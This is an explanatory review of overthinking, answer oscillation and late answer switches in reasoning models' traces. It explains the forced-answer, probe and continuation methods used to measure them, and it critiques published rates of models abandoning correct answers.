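# Oscillation and Late Answer Switches in the Long Reasoning of AI Models

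## What long reasoning traces are and how they go wrong

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. On a mathematics problem, the trace usually contains a restatement of the question, a first attempt, some checks of that attempt and often a few fresh starts. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 but kept its traces hidden. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes R1 as the first highly capable reasoning model whose traces anyone could read.

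Reasoning models do much better than their predecessors at mathematics, programming and science. But in its trace, a model may write down the right answer and keep reasoning for pages, go back and forth between two candidate answers, or finish on an answer that the earlier steps do not support.

### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe this process as a loop in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. The model takes in the question and everything it has written so far, and computes a score z_v for every token v in its vocabulary. The probability of token v is exp(z_v) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all tokens. The software picks one token, usually at random with those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats these steps until the model produces a special end token or hits a length limit.

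The model cannot delete text in this loop. A wrong early step stays in the trace, and the model can correct it only by writing more text that overrides it. Because of the random draw, the same model can also write quite different traces for the same question and reach different answers.

Many reasoning models write their trace between two special tokens. The second is the end-of-thinking marker, and everything after it is the reply. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats the output as a trace R followed by an answer A. The model predicts the marker as it would any other token, so at every step of the trace it can either stop thinking or continue. It then generates the reply one token at a time in the same way, with the whole trace as input, but no rule forces the reply to agree with the trace.

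A longer trace takes more test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering a question rather than during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes much of the recent progress in AI to this extra computation and to better late-stage training, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) recorded an average of 8,281 tokens of thinking per answer across six models and four groups of test questions.

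### Where the long traces and the "wait" came from

Developers first train a base model to continue text from a huge collection of examples. Later they use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For reasoning models, the reward typically depends only on the final answer. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known recipe in *DeepSeek-R1*. They applied it directly to a base model to make R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1.

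For each question the model wrote 16 responses, each up to 32,768 tokens long (later 65,536). The reward for correctness came from a simple rule that compared the final answer with the known correct one, or from a compiler that ran the program against test cases. A second reward was for format, which required the trace to be between its two markers. Nobody graded the reasoning. Each response then received an "advantage", its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Counting only the reward for correctness, if 4 of the 16 responses are right, each right response gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. So a trace that reaches the correct answer and then re-checks it six times gets the same reward as one that reaches it and stops, and training reinforces the six re-checks along with the step that reached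 the answer.

During this training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent. Guo and colleagues show a trace in which the model stops partway through its algebra, writes that this is an "aha moment", and starts over. They took this as a sign that reinforcement learning had produced self-reflection that nobody had taught the model.

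That account now seems to overstate the role of reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues ran the base model behind R1-Zero on 500 mathematics questions and found "wait" and "aha" in its output before any reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues themselves report that the base model's training data included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, and the words may well have come from those answers.

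Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, then traced the word "wait" through the training histories of many open models. They looked at 18 cases of reinforcement learning on base models that did not use the word. Accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the 18 cases the word stayed below 0.05 uses per thousand tokens. When developers trained 14 such base models on other models' reasoning traces, 13 picked it up. In OLMo-3, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage, the rate rose from 0.04 to about 4 per thousand tokens during a middle stage of training whose data included such traces, and reinforcement learning then raised it from about 5 to almost 13. A different reinforcement learning recipe removed a "wait" habit that the researchers had planted, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. So the word mostly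 comes from training data, and reinforcement learning may multiply it, leave it alone or remove it. These results cover models of up to 32 billion parameters on English mathematics problems, and the largest commercial models could differ.

Some of the growth in length may be an artefact as well. Liu and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's training formula divides each response's contribution by its length. If a 1,000-token wrong response and a 10,000-token one have the same advantage, each token of the longer one receives a tenth of the penalty, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. (For right answers, the same division favours shorter ones.) When they removed this division, along with a second normalisation, wrong responses stopped getting longer and longer.

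The word "wait" in a trace is some evidence of a mistake, but it also often follows sound steps. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 partly written solutions, some with a planted arithmetic error, and checked whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote it after 73.7% of the solutions with an error and 25.4% of those without one.

### One trace, five endings

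Take a small invented problem. A carpenter saws a 12-metre plank into 3-metre pieces: how many cuts does that take? The answer is 3, because the last cut frees two pieces at once. The tempting wrong answer is 4. Suppose a model's trace opens like this:

> 12 divided by 3 is 4, so 4 cuts. Wait, 4 is the number of pieces. The cuts fall at 3, 6 and 9 metres, so 3 cuts.

Here are five ways it could go from there.

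| What the model writes next | Reply | Name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing more; the trace ends. | 3 | Useful self-correction |
| "Let me check. 4 pieces need 4 − 1 = 3 cuts. Or count them: one, two, three. Yes, 3." | 3 | Verbose overthinking |
| "Let me check. The first piece starts at 0, so the cuts are at 0, 3, 6 and 9. That makes 4." | 4 | Harmful overthinking |
| "Or 4, one for each piece? No, 3. But 12 divided by 3 is 4. No, 3. Then again, there are 4 pieces..." | 3 or 4 | Oscillation |
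| "Good, that covers the whole plank." | 4 | Unjustified late switch |

In the first row, the model points out a specific error, and correcting it leads to the new answer. Long traces are meant to allow this kind of correction. A model that never wrote "wait" or something similar would have answered 4.

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) call overthinking verbose if the model continues past a correct answer but still has it at the end, and harmful if the model loses it. Oscillation means that the model keeps returning to the same candidate answers, whatever its final answer is. One brief flip away from an answer and back does not count. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the term "answer thrashing" for episodes in which a model keeps writing an answer or word it has just rejected. A switch is unjustified if the text before it contains no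 new evidence, calculation or discovered error.

These names describe different things, so more than one can apply to the same trace. The last row of the table is also a case of harmful overthinking, since the model had 3 and replied 4. A careful reader can find and reject the bad argument in the third row (there is no cut at 0 metres), but the last row contains no argument to reject. An unjustified switch can also lead to the right answer, and a test that scores only final answers will then count it as a success.

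### The word "overthinking"

Chen, Xu and colleagues at Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University brought the term into the study of reasoning models in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (December 2024). They asked models to add 2 and 3. One reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, produced 13 successive solutions, including checks in binary and Roman numerals. The first solution took 39 tokens and the whole response took 901. On average, the reasoning models used 1,953% more tokens on this question than ordinary language models did.

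Chen and colleagues then found that, among responses to three sets of school-level mathematics problems that contained the correct answer somewhere, the first solution was already correct in more than 92%. This figure leaves out responses that never reached the answer, so it does not mean that first attempts are right 92% of the time. The models also wrote more rounds of solution for the easy competition problems than for the hard ones (3.7 against 3.0 for QwQ and 4.6 against 3.9 for R1), which is roughly the opposite of what one would want.

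Their concern was mainly waste, now called verbose overthinking. It is easy to find in later models too. The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* reproduces a trace that reaches the correct answer after 500 tokens and uses another 452 to confirm it. *Shallow-Deep Networks* had already applied the word "overthinking" in 2018 to image-recognition networks whose middle layers already had the right label. It distinguished a "wasteful" effect from a "destructive" one, where further processing turned the right label into a wrong one. Research on reasoning models made much the same distinction several years later.

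### Underthinking

A model can also drop a promising line of thought before working it out. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) named this underthinking in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. On the plank problem, a model might start to mark off the cuts, break off with "alternatively, let me set up an equation", break off again to think about fence posts, and then guess.

Wang and colleagues give a real example, a geometry problem on which QwQ-32B-Preview went through 25 lines of thought. In the first, which took 411 tokens, the model recognised the two equations as ellipses, and continuing would have led to the answer. But it abandoned this approach, wrote about 7,270 more tokens and ended with a guess that nothing in the trace supported. Across their tests, wrong responses from reasoning models were on average 225% longer than right ones and changed direction 418% more often. More than 70%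 of the wrong responses contained at least one line of thought that could have led to the correct answer. This last figure is approximate because it relies on other language models as judges, which were right in about 82% of cases when the researchers checked them.

Underthinking is the opposite of overthinking in that the model leaves ideas unfinished, but an underthinking trace can still be long. The ellipse trace ran to 7,681 tokens, which was far too long, and still did not finish its first idea, so telling the model to think less or more would not obviously have helped.

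### Trust and stopping

People read traces to check an answer, and developers use automated monitors to scan them for signs of misbehaviour. Both uses depend on faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reflects what determined the answer. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, describe unfaithfulness as a divergence between the model's internal computation and its written reasoning. If the plank trace arrives at 3 and the reply is 4, something other than the visible steps produced the 4. Pages of re-checking after a correct answer raise a milder doubt, because the model may have settled on the answer before writing them.

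More thinking helps a model only up to a point. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model of the R1 family answered 41.4% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly with a budget of 2,000 tokens, 55.6% with 10,000 and 53.1% with 16,000. Marjanović and colleagues found that the best length varies from problem to problem, and that R1 could not adjust the length of its traces accordingly. The model has no answer key while it works, so it can't be sure when to stop. Stopping early can keep it from abandoning a right answer, but can also prevent it from correcting a wrong one, as it would have in the plank trace, where the first answer was 4.

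## How changes of answer are measured inside a trace

A model can write for pages without naming a candidate answer, so the text of a trace often doesn't show which answer the model would give at a particular point. To find out, researchers cut the trace off at that point, make the model answer immediately, and record this forced answer. Repeating this at many points in one trace produces an answer trajectory, a list of forced answers in which every change counts as a switch.

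### Forced answering

Datta and colleagues let a model finish its trace, split the trace into n sentences, and then do the following for each i from 0 to n:

1. Keep the first i sentences and drop the rest.
2. Append the end-of-thinking marker, which starts the reply.
3. Append an answer prefix, the start of a reply that leaves room only for the answer. For multiple-choice questions the prefix is `{"answer": "`, after which the natural next token is A, B, C or D.
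4. Record the model's answer as A_i.

The trajectory is the list A_0, A_1, ..., A_n. A_0 is the answer the model gives from the question alone, before any reasoning. On the plank problem, a model cut off after "12 divided by 3 is 4, so 4 cuts" would presumably answer 4, or 3 if cut off two sentences later.

For multiple-choice and numeric questions, Datta and colleagues record the most probable answer rather than sampling one, so switches in these trajectories don't come from randomness in choosing the answer. They use only numeric questions whose answer is a single token. Search queries are harder to compare because their wording varies, so the researchers turn each query into a vector and treat two queries as the same answer if their cosine similarity is at least 0.9.

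The trajectory ends with A_n, the forced answer after the complete trace, and does not include the model's actual reply. Detecting a model that reaches 3 in its reasoning but replies 4 requires comparing the reply with A_n separately.

### Counting switches and flips

Let [X] be 1 if the statement X is true and 0 if it is false. The number of switches is

> Σ [A_i ≠ A_{i+1}], summed over i = 0, ..., n − 1

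and the index of the last switch is

> t* = the largest i for which A_i ≠ A_{i+1}

with t* = −1 if the answer never changes. The tokens after the last switch are those that follow sentence t* + 1.

Many switches reverse almost at once. Datta and colleagues call such a reversal a transient answer flip: the model leaves an answer, spends at most k steps elsewhere, and returns. They set k = 3 and count

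> Σ [for some ℓ from 1 to k, the answers A_{i+1}, ..., A_{i+ℓ} all differ from A_i, and A_{i+ℓ+1} = A_i], summed over i = 0, ..., n − k − 1

To filter out these flips they use "hold-for-k" smoothing, which accepts a new answer only after it has appeared k times in a row. If Ã_i is the smoothed answer at step i, then

> Ã_i = A_i if the last k answers up to and including A_i are all the same; otherwise Ã_i = Ã_{i−1}

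The rule uses only past answers, so it can run while the model is still writing.

Suppose a seven-sentence trace gives the eight forced answers in the top row below. The smoothed row takes A_0 as its starting value.

| | A_0 | A_1 | A_2 | A_3 | A_4 | A_5 | A_6 | A_7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forced answer | C | C | B | C | C | D | D | D |
| After hold-for-2 | C | C | C | C | C | C | D | D |

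The answer switches three times, from C to B, B to C, and C to D. The last switch is from the fifth entry to the sixth, so t* = 4, and the answer does not change in the two sentences after it. One transient flip starts at A_1, where the answer goes from C to B and then back to C. Hold-for-2 removes this flip because B never appears twice in a row. It keeps the change to D but records it one step later, when D appears for the second time.

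Smoothing removes rapid oscillation along with the noise. If the forced answers run C, B, C, B, C, B, hold-for-2 changes every answer to C because no answer appears twice in a row. The flip count has a different weakness. Its sum stops k steps before the end, so it misses flips that begin very late. If A_6 in the table were C instead of D, the formula would still give a single flip.

A switch count also gives a move from 51% for B to 51% for C the same weight as a move from 99% for B to 99% for C. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) forced an answer 100 times after each sentence and measured how far the distribution of answers had shifted. Sentences that carried out a calculation shifted it most. They warn, though, that earlier sentences may already have fixed what that calculation would be, so the sentence where the answers shift may not be the one that determined them.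 In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) also tracked the probabilities after each step. In several model families, they typically found a sharp change from temporary guesses to a stable, confident answer, often within a single step.

### What the trajectories look like

Datta and colleagues applied their measures to open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and to OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. Besides multiple-choice and numeric questions, they used tasks in which the model had to write a search query or pick one software tool from a list. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

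| Task | Traces with no switch | Switches per trace | Switches after smoothing | Transient flips | Tokens after last switch (smoothed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 3.59 | 0.61 | 2.02 | 555 (867) |
| Numeric answer | 19.4% | 7.15 | 1.64 | 3.40 | 847 (1,193) |
| Search query | 53.5% | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 148 (107) |
| Tool selection | 97.7% | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 647 (856) |

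Their main findings are that this model's answer changes in only 32% of queries and that it writes 760 more tokens on average after the last switch. Both numbers seem to come from the smoothed trajectories. Without smoothing, the table implies that the answer changes in roughly 37 to 43% of queries and that 500 to 550 tokens follow the last switch, depending on how one weights the four tasks. The token averages also appear to leave out traces with no switch. Every token in those traces would count as coming after the last switch, so including them should raise the multiple-choice share well above the reported 35.7%.

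The 32% is an average over very different tasks, so it depends on the mix of questions in the test as well as on the model. About four in five traces on numeric questions contain a switch, compared with almost none on tool selection. A test with more tool-selection questions would have produced a lower figure.

Across the models, Datta and colleagues found about three transient flips per trace on multiple-choice and numeric tasks. The flips are concentrated in a minority of traces. In Qwen3-4B's multiple-choice traces, 58.6% have no switch, so the others must average almost nine each. Smoothing reduces that average to about two, so most of the switches are brief.

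Models switch answers more often on harder questions. On the 2026 AIME competition, Datta and colleagues counted 14.3 switches per trace, or 2.1 after smoothing. Only 16% of the tokens came after the last raw switch, compared with 43% for Qwen3-4B on the numeric questions. With smoothing, the AIME figure rises to 33%. The point at which a model appears to settle on an answer to such problems therefore depends heavily on whether a brief late flip counts as a change of answer.

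Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, report a similar-sounding figure: across five models and five sets of mathematics and science questions, 41 to 52% of reasoning tokens come after the model has reached its final answer. But they looked for the first forced answer that matched the final one, not for the last switch. If the worked trajectory ended in C instead of D, the entire trace would be redundant by this measure because C first appears at A_0, even though the model moved to D and came back only at the last step. The 41 to 52% therefore includes some text in which the model was still changing its answer.

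Some evidence of early answers comes from outside mathematics too. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), which covers questions about future events, reports that an answer forced with no reasoning matched the model's usual answer on 67% of test questions, and on 56% of those from the first quarter of 2026. Even when the two answers matched, the model could still have switched to another answer and back while reasoning.

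### Probes, outside readers and repeated continuations

Forced answering interrupts the model, but researchers can also look for the answer without interfering, using tools such as a probe. A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes one token's activation vector h, computes a score w·h + b for each possible answer, and converts the scores into probabilities. Researchers fit w and b on traces whose final answers they already have. If the probe then predicts the final answers of new traces from activations in their opening sentences, those activations already contain information about the answer.

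In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) built probes for DeepSeek-R1 and the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. Linear probes did little better than chance, probably because no single token carries the answer reliably at every point of a long trace. Attention probes worked, using a weighted average of the activations over all tokens so far, with weights learned in training. The researchers trained these probes on traces cut at random lengths so that they would work at any point.

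The other method is to have a second language model read the trace up to the cut. Boppana and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash which of the four options the trace had settled on. It could also answer "N/A", so it had less need to solve the question itself. On easy questions, probes and forced answers revealed the final answer well before the second model could identify it.

A probe can pick up information that has no effect on the reply, and a reader can misread the trace. But unlike a probe or a trajectory, a reader can judge whether the text before a switch contains a reason for it, so finding unjustified switches requires both a trajectory and a reader.

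A fourth approach is to let the model continue from the cut many times and record its final answers. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, did this with sixteen open models. For each prefix of a trace, they estimated p_k(a), the probability that the model will end with answer a if it continues from step k. They counted a switch when the most probable answer changed, and a return when an answer regained the lead after losing it. The return count is the closest of these measures to oscillation as defined here. For the forced answers C, B, C, B, C, B, it is four, whereas hold-for-2 gives no switches.

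These probabilities describe the model's eventual answer, which can differ from the one it would give now. For example, a model might always write 4 first on the plank problem and then always correct itself to 3. Its forced answer after the first sentence is 4, but all its continuations end in 3, so p_k shows no switch. Sampling also takes much more compute, since each continuation can be as long as the rest of the trace, while a forced answer takes a few tokens.

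### How far to trust a forced answer

A forced answer may not match the answer the model favored at that point, because cutting the trace and adding a prompt puts the model in a situation it would not have reached by itself. The wording of the prompt also has a large effect. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, cut traces on 100 mathematics problems after 10% of their length and tried five forcing phrases. Depending on the phrase, the share of correct forced answers ranged from 5% to 41% with Qwen3-32B and from 0% to 26% with GPT-OSS-120B. Phrases leading into the boxed answer that these models normally write generally did better than a prompt for a bare number.

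When Wang and Zhu let the models continue freely from the same cuts, the models got the right answer about 80% and 94% of the time. On the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... + 99 − 100, all eight continuations of one trace reached −50, while the forced answer was 50. On another problem, the forced answer was an intermediate value of the calculation. Wang and Zhu conclude that the answer is already there but forcing fails to extract it.

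For the easier mathematics problems, that conclusion looks too strong. With no prefix and a majority vote over eight fresh attempts, Qwen3-32B solved 87.6% of the problems it was capable of solving, compared with 89.0% for continuations from the 10% cut. So the continuations may mostly show that the model can solve the problem again. A wrong forced answer at 10% may simply mean that the model hasn't worked out the answer yet.

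The gap between forced answers and free continuation narrows later in the trace. In a finer test on 50 problems, forced answers were right 32% of the time after 2% of the trace and 91% of the time after half of it, when they did about as well as free continuation. This suggests that forced answering measures late switches more reliably than early ones.

Even a run of identical forced answers doesn't prove that a model has finished reasoning. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) waited until Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, had given the same forced answer four times in a row, then compared several ways of continuing from the same text. Across 387 questions, the repeated answer was right 39.5% of the time. Accuracy rose to 49.4% when the trace was ended there and the model wrote a normal reply, and to 53.2% when the model kept thinking. A normal reply, unlike a bare answer, leaves room for a few more lines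 of calculation. Studies that allow this extra calculation therefore measure something different from studies that don't, even if both call the result a forced answer.

Measured redundancy also depends on which model answers from the cut trace. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, took correct traces, found the first cut at which a forced answer was right, and defined redundancy as the share of steps after that point. For Qwen3-30B on a standard set of competition problems, redundancy was 91% when the model itself answered, but 31% when GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary language model, answered from the same text. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 69% and 58%. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is unusually good at reading traces in its own style. It may also just be better at the problems. In at least half of its correct traces, it could give the right answer after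 one opening step, so the trace can't have contributed much.

The number of switches counted also depends on the spacing of the cuts. Datta and colleagues cut after every sentence, Boppana and colleagues work with paragraphs, and Wang and Zhu mostly cut at every tenth of the trace. If we keep only every second answer in the worked trajectory, starting from A_0 gives C, B, C, D, which has three switches, while starting from A_1 gives C, C, D, D, which has one. The value of k depends on the spacing too, since three sentences and three paragraphs are very different amounts of text. Some measures are less sensitive to spacing. When Zhai and colleagues changed the rule for merging short fragments into steps, DeepSeek-R1's redundancy changed by less than a point, but they were locating a single position in the trace, not counting switches.

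Datta and colleagues studied fairly small models and say that larger ones, or much longer traces, might behave differently. They found no consistent trend with size, but Boppana and colleagues found one on general-knowledge questions. In the full 671-billion-parameter R1, probes could predict the final answer near the start of the trace, while in smaller related models their accuracy rose mostly towards the end. Forced answering also improved relative to probes as the models got bigger, possibly because small models perform worse when made to answer abruptly. Some of the flips in a small model's trajectory may therefore come from the interruption itself. Outsiders cannot check this for most commercial models, because forced answering requires the raw trace and a way to make the model continue from an edited copy of it.

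## How often models abandon a correct answer

Forced answers let researchers count the traces in which a model had the right answer at some point but ended on a wrong one. Published rates range from about 2% to 33% of questions. Some of that spread comes from differences in models and tests, but a good deal of it is probably due to how little some studies require to count a model as having had the answer.

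### The first correct prefix

Caldarella and colleagues start from the first correct prefix, the shortest opening part of a trace that gives a correct forced answer. If A_0, ..., A_n is the answer trajectory and y the correct answer, this prefix ends at step

> τ = the smallest i for which A_i = y, with τ = ∞ if there is none

Everything after step τ is overthinking, verbose if A_n = y and harmful otherwise. So for one trace

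> h = [τ < ∞ and A_n ≠ y]

and the harmful rate H is the average of h over all questions in the test, including those on which the model never had the right answer.

If the forced answers on the plank problem are 4, 3, 4, 4, then τ = 1 and h = 1, although the model had the right answer, 3, at only one of the four points. If they are 3, 4, 4, 3, then h = 0, because the model returned to the right answer by the last point.

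In this study each line of a trace is one step, and the forcing phrase begins "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem". A small second model then picks the answer out of the reply. They compare the model's normal accuracy with that of an oracle stop, which ends each trace at its first correct prefix. The oracle needs the answer key, so it is a yardstick and not a usable method. These are the results for two models on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions at graduate level, and on the 2025 AIME competition:

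| Model and test | No reasoning | Model's own length | Oracle stop | H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

Apart from rounding, H always equals the gap between the two columns before it. The oracle is correct on a question if any forced answer in the trace is right, and the model is correct if the last one is, so the gap is exactly the share of traces with h = 1. The large oracle gain and the high harmful rate are therefore the same finding. On GPQA, half of Qwen3's wrong answers (22.1 of 44.2 points) came from traces that had produced the right answer earlier.

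Most of the study covers models that read images as well as text. Their harmful rates ranged from 3.9%, for DualMind-VLM on questions about diagrams, to 23.3%, for R1-VL on a hard set of visual mathematics problems.

The AIME figures may rest on very few traces. Caldarella and colleagues don't give the number, even in their appendix. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, and one run on all of them can't produce 58.3%, since 17 correct answers make 56.7% and 18 make 60%. The smallest samples that fit the reported percentages are 12 traces for Qwen3 and 18 for InternS1. A shared set of 36 also fits, as do several runs on all 30 problems. If Qwen3 had only 12 traces, its 33.3% would be four traces, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 65%.

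### What goes wrong after the correct answer

To find out how models abandon correct answers, Caldarella and colleagues had another language model compare the last correct prefix with the full trace in 4,842 harmful traces and classify each error as visual, calculation or logical. In one visual case, the model correctly counted six missing bricks, then wrote that two were missing on the right side and changed its answer to five. In a calculation case, the model derived x = 61° from 2x = 23°. In a logical case, the model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared, then switched to herring, although by its own explanation herring would increase.

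Calculation errors were never the largest group for any model on any test, and were often below 10%. Logical errors reached 70.9% for R1-VL on one set of mathematics problems with diagrams, and visual errors reached 73.8% for another model on a different set.

So models rarely abandon a correct answer because of bad arithmetic, at least when they work from images. All 4,842 traces came from image-reading models, so the split is weak evidence about GPQA or AIME, where the model has no image to look at again. The "logical" group also includes revisions for which the model gives no reason, and there is no separate count of those. The judge had to pick one of the three errors even in doubtful cases, and it had no option for a trace whose early answer was right only by luck.

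### Lucky guesses

A single correct forced answer is enough to set τ, so a lucky guess counts as reaching the answer. Take a model that knows nothing about a question and guesses afresh among four options at each of ten points, the tenth being its final answer. The final answer is wrong with probability 0.75. At least one of the nine earlier guesses is right with probability 1 − 0.75^9, or about 0.925. So

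> H = 0.75 × (1 − 0.75^9) ≈ 0.69

The model's chance of being right is 25% at every point, so it would score 25%, as would any stopping rule that works without the answer key. The oracle stop would score 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%. Reading these scores like those in the table above would wrongly suggest that the model had worked out the correct answer and then abandoned it in 69% of its traces, and that it could almost quadruple its score by stopping at the right time.

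Qwen3 on GPQA is far from that extreme. With about 125 lines per trace, blind guessing on every question would raise H to almost 75%, but the reported value is 22.1%. Guessing on only some of the questions could still produce that value. Suppose the model works out the answer to 48.4% of them, keeps guessing on 29.5%, and sticks to wrong answers on the remaining 22.1%. The guesses then add about 7.4 points to its own score and nearly all of the 29.5 to the oracle's. The totals are 55.8% and 77.9%, which match the reported figures, even though the model never abandons an answer it worked out. The two accuracies therefore can't rule out luck as the explanation, though this example doesn't show that luck is the explanation.

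Some early correct answers must be lucky guesses. Qwen3 scored 37.0% on GPQA with no reasoning, where blind guessing gives 25%. If it either knew the answer or guessed blindly, it knew 16% of the answers and guessed another 21% correctly. An early correct answer can also have only a narrow lead over another option, which a forced answer doesn't show. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) scored the answer options at several points in traces that ended wrong. Before any reasoning, the correct option led the eventual wrong one by only 0.285 to 0.268, and by a quarter of the way through, the wrong option was ahead.

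The same doubt applies to Song, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkBrake*, who tried an oracle stop at every sentence boundary. It raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 8 points on average and recovered 61% of its failures on AIME problems. They conclude that many failures come from overthinking and not from inability. But an AIME trace can run to hundreds of sentences, and every one of them gives the oracle another try. (The same model got 3.3% on AIME 2025 when made to answer without thinking. The 25.0% in the table above is oddly high beside that, though a different version of Qwen3 or a more generous answer prompt could account for it.)

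Caldarella and colleagues reply that if harmful overthinking were mostly random fluctuation, it would be more common in multiple-choice questions, where a random answer is often right, than in free-form ones. But they found that among the image questions a model answered correctly at some point, it abandoned the correct answer in 24% of free-form cases and 11% of multiple-choice cases.

Blind guessing among a few options can't explain the rate on free-form questions. Beyond that, the comparison with multiple-choice is weaker than it looks, because the two groups contain different questions. If the free-form questions are harder and take longer traces, a model has more chances to reach the correct answer along the way and more chances to end up wrong. For the text-only models, the free-form questions come from AIME and the multiple-choice questions from GPQA, and Qwen3's traces were three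 times as long on AIME.

The number of tries can matter even when there are many possible answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a model that guessed one at random after each of 372 lines, the average for Qwen3, would have an H of about 31%. Qwen3 clearly isn't guessing this way, because its first correct prefix came after 30 lines on average, while random guesses would put it near line 175. But repeated guesses among a few plausible answers could also raise H by chance, and the free-form result doesn't rule this out. It also doesn't show how much luck contributes to results on multiple-choice tests such as GPQA.

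The researchers also checked whether τ depends on which trace happens to be sampled. They generated new traces with one image-reading model on one test and found that mostly the same questions needed little or much reasoning. This is evidence against τ being pure noise. The evidence is weaker for answers given before any reasoning, because these hardly depend on the trace, and a model that slightly favours the right option may make the same lucky guess every time.

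A stricter test than forcing an answer is to require that the trace itself contain the correct answer. *DyCon* (2026) used a language model to find the first step that does. The median position of that step was 33% of the way through the trace for QwQ-32B and 43% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. When Caldarella and colleagues forced answers from Qwen3 on GPQA, the first correct prefix came earlier, after an average of 29 of 126 lines (23%). The two studies used different questions, so the difference is only weak evidence that some forced answers are correct before the model has worked anything out.

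### Measuring loss without counting luck

Generating several answers at the same point in a trace more directly distinguishes real drops in accuracy from chance variation. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) picked random positions in recorded traces and generated eight answers at each. For every pair of positions in a trace, they measured how much the share of correct answers fell from the earlier position to the later one, counting rises as zero, and then averaged these drops. With only eight answers per position, some drops will appear by chance. To correct for this, they fitted the best curve that never falls to the shares of correct answers, simulated the noise around it, and subtracted the drops that the noise alone produced.

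The remaining excess averaged 1.17 percentage points. The worst case was 3.55 points, for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions. A pure guesser would show no excess, since its chance of being right never changes. So models do lose correct answers, and luck does not explain all of the losses. The figure averages over all pairs of positions, including many between which nothing happened, so it can't be compared directly with H.

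Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, start from the decision that a stopping rule has to make. At step t of a trace there are two probabilities:

- the commitment π_t, the probability that the answer the model would give now is correct
- the verdict Φ_t, the probability that the answer it will end with, if it goes on, is correct

Stopping at t changes expected accuracy by π_t − Φ_t. For the four-option guesser, both terms are 0.25, so stopping at t does not change expected accuracy, even though H is 69%.

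The verdict alone can't settle the matter. Two traces may both have a 50% chance of ending correct, while the answer available now is right with probability 75% in one and 25% in the other. Stopping helps with the first and hurts with the second. Following the verdict over time doesn't help either, because an exact forecast of the final outcome already includes whatever good or harm further thinking will do. Its expected next value is its present value:

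> E[Φ_{t+1} | everything up to t] = Φ_t

This is the "conserved verdict" of the title. The commitment, on the other hand, can drift. Let b_s be its expected change at step s. When the trace ends, the current answer is the final answer, so the two probabilities are equal. The gap at step t must therefore be the total drift still to come, with the sign reversed:

> π_t − Φ_t = −E[Σ b_s | everything up to t], summed over s from t to the end

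If further thinking will on balance wear the answer down by 10 points, the commitment is 10 points above the verdict.

To measure the gap, Zhou and colleagues ran a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the R1 family on 500 competition-style mathematics problems. They forced an answer every 512 tokens and capped traces at 4,096 tokens. In 379 traces, the model had a correct answer at some checkpoint within the first 2,048 tokens. They had the model continue four times from the text up to the first such checkpoint in each trace, regardless of what the original trace did afterwards.

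Continuing to reason lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the correct answer, and at 13 points at least two of the four lost it. Nearly half of all the losses came from the 12 points whose original traces had ended wrong. New continuations from those points kept the correct answer 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% from all the others.

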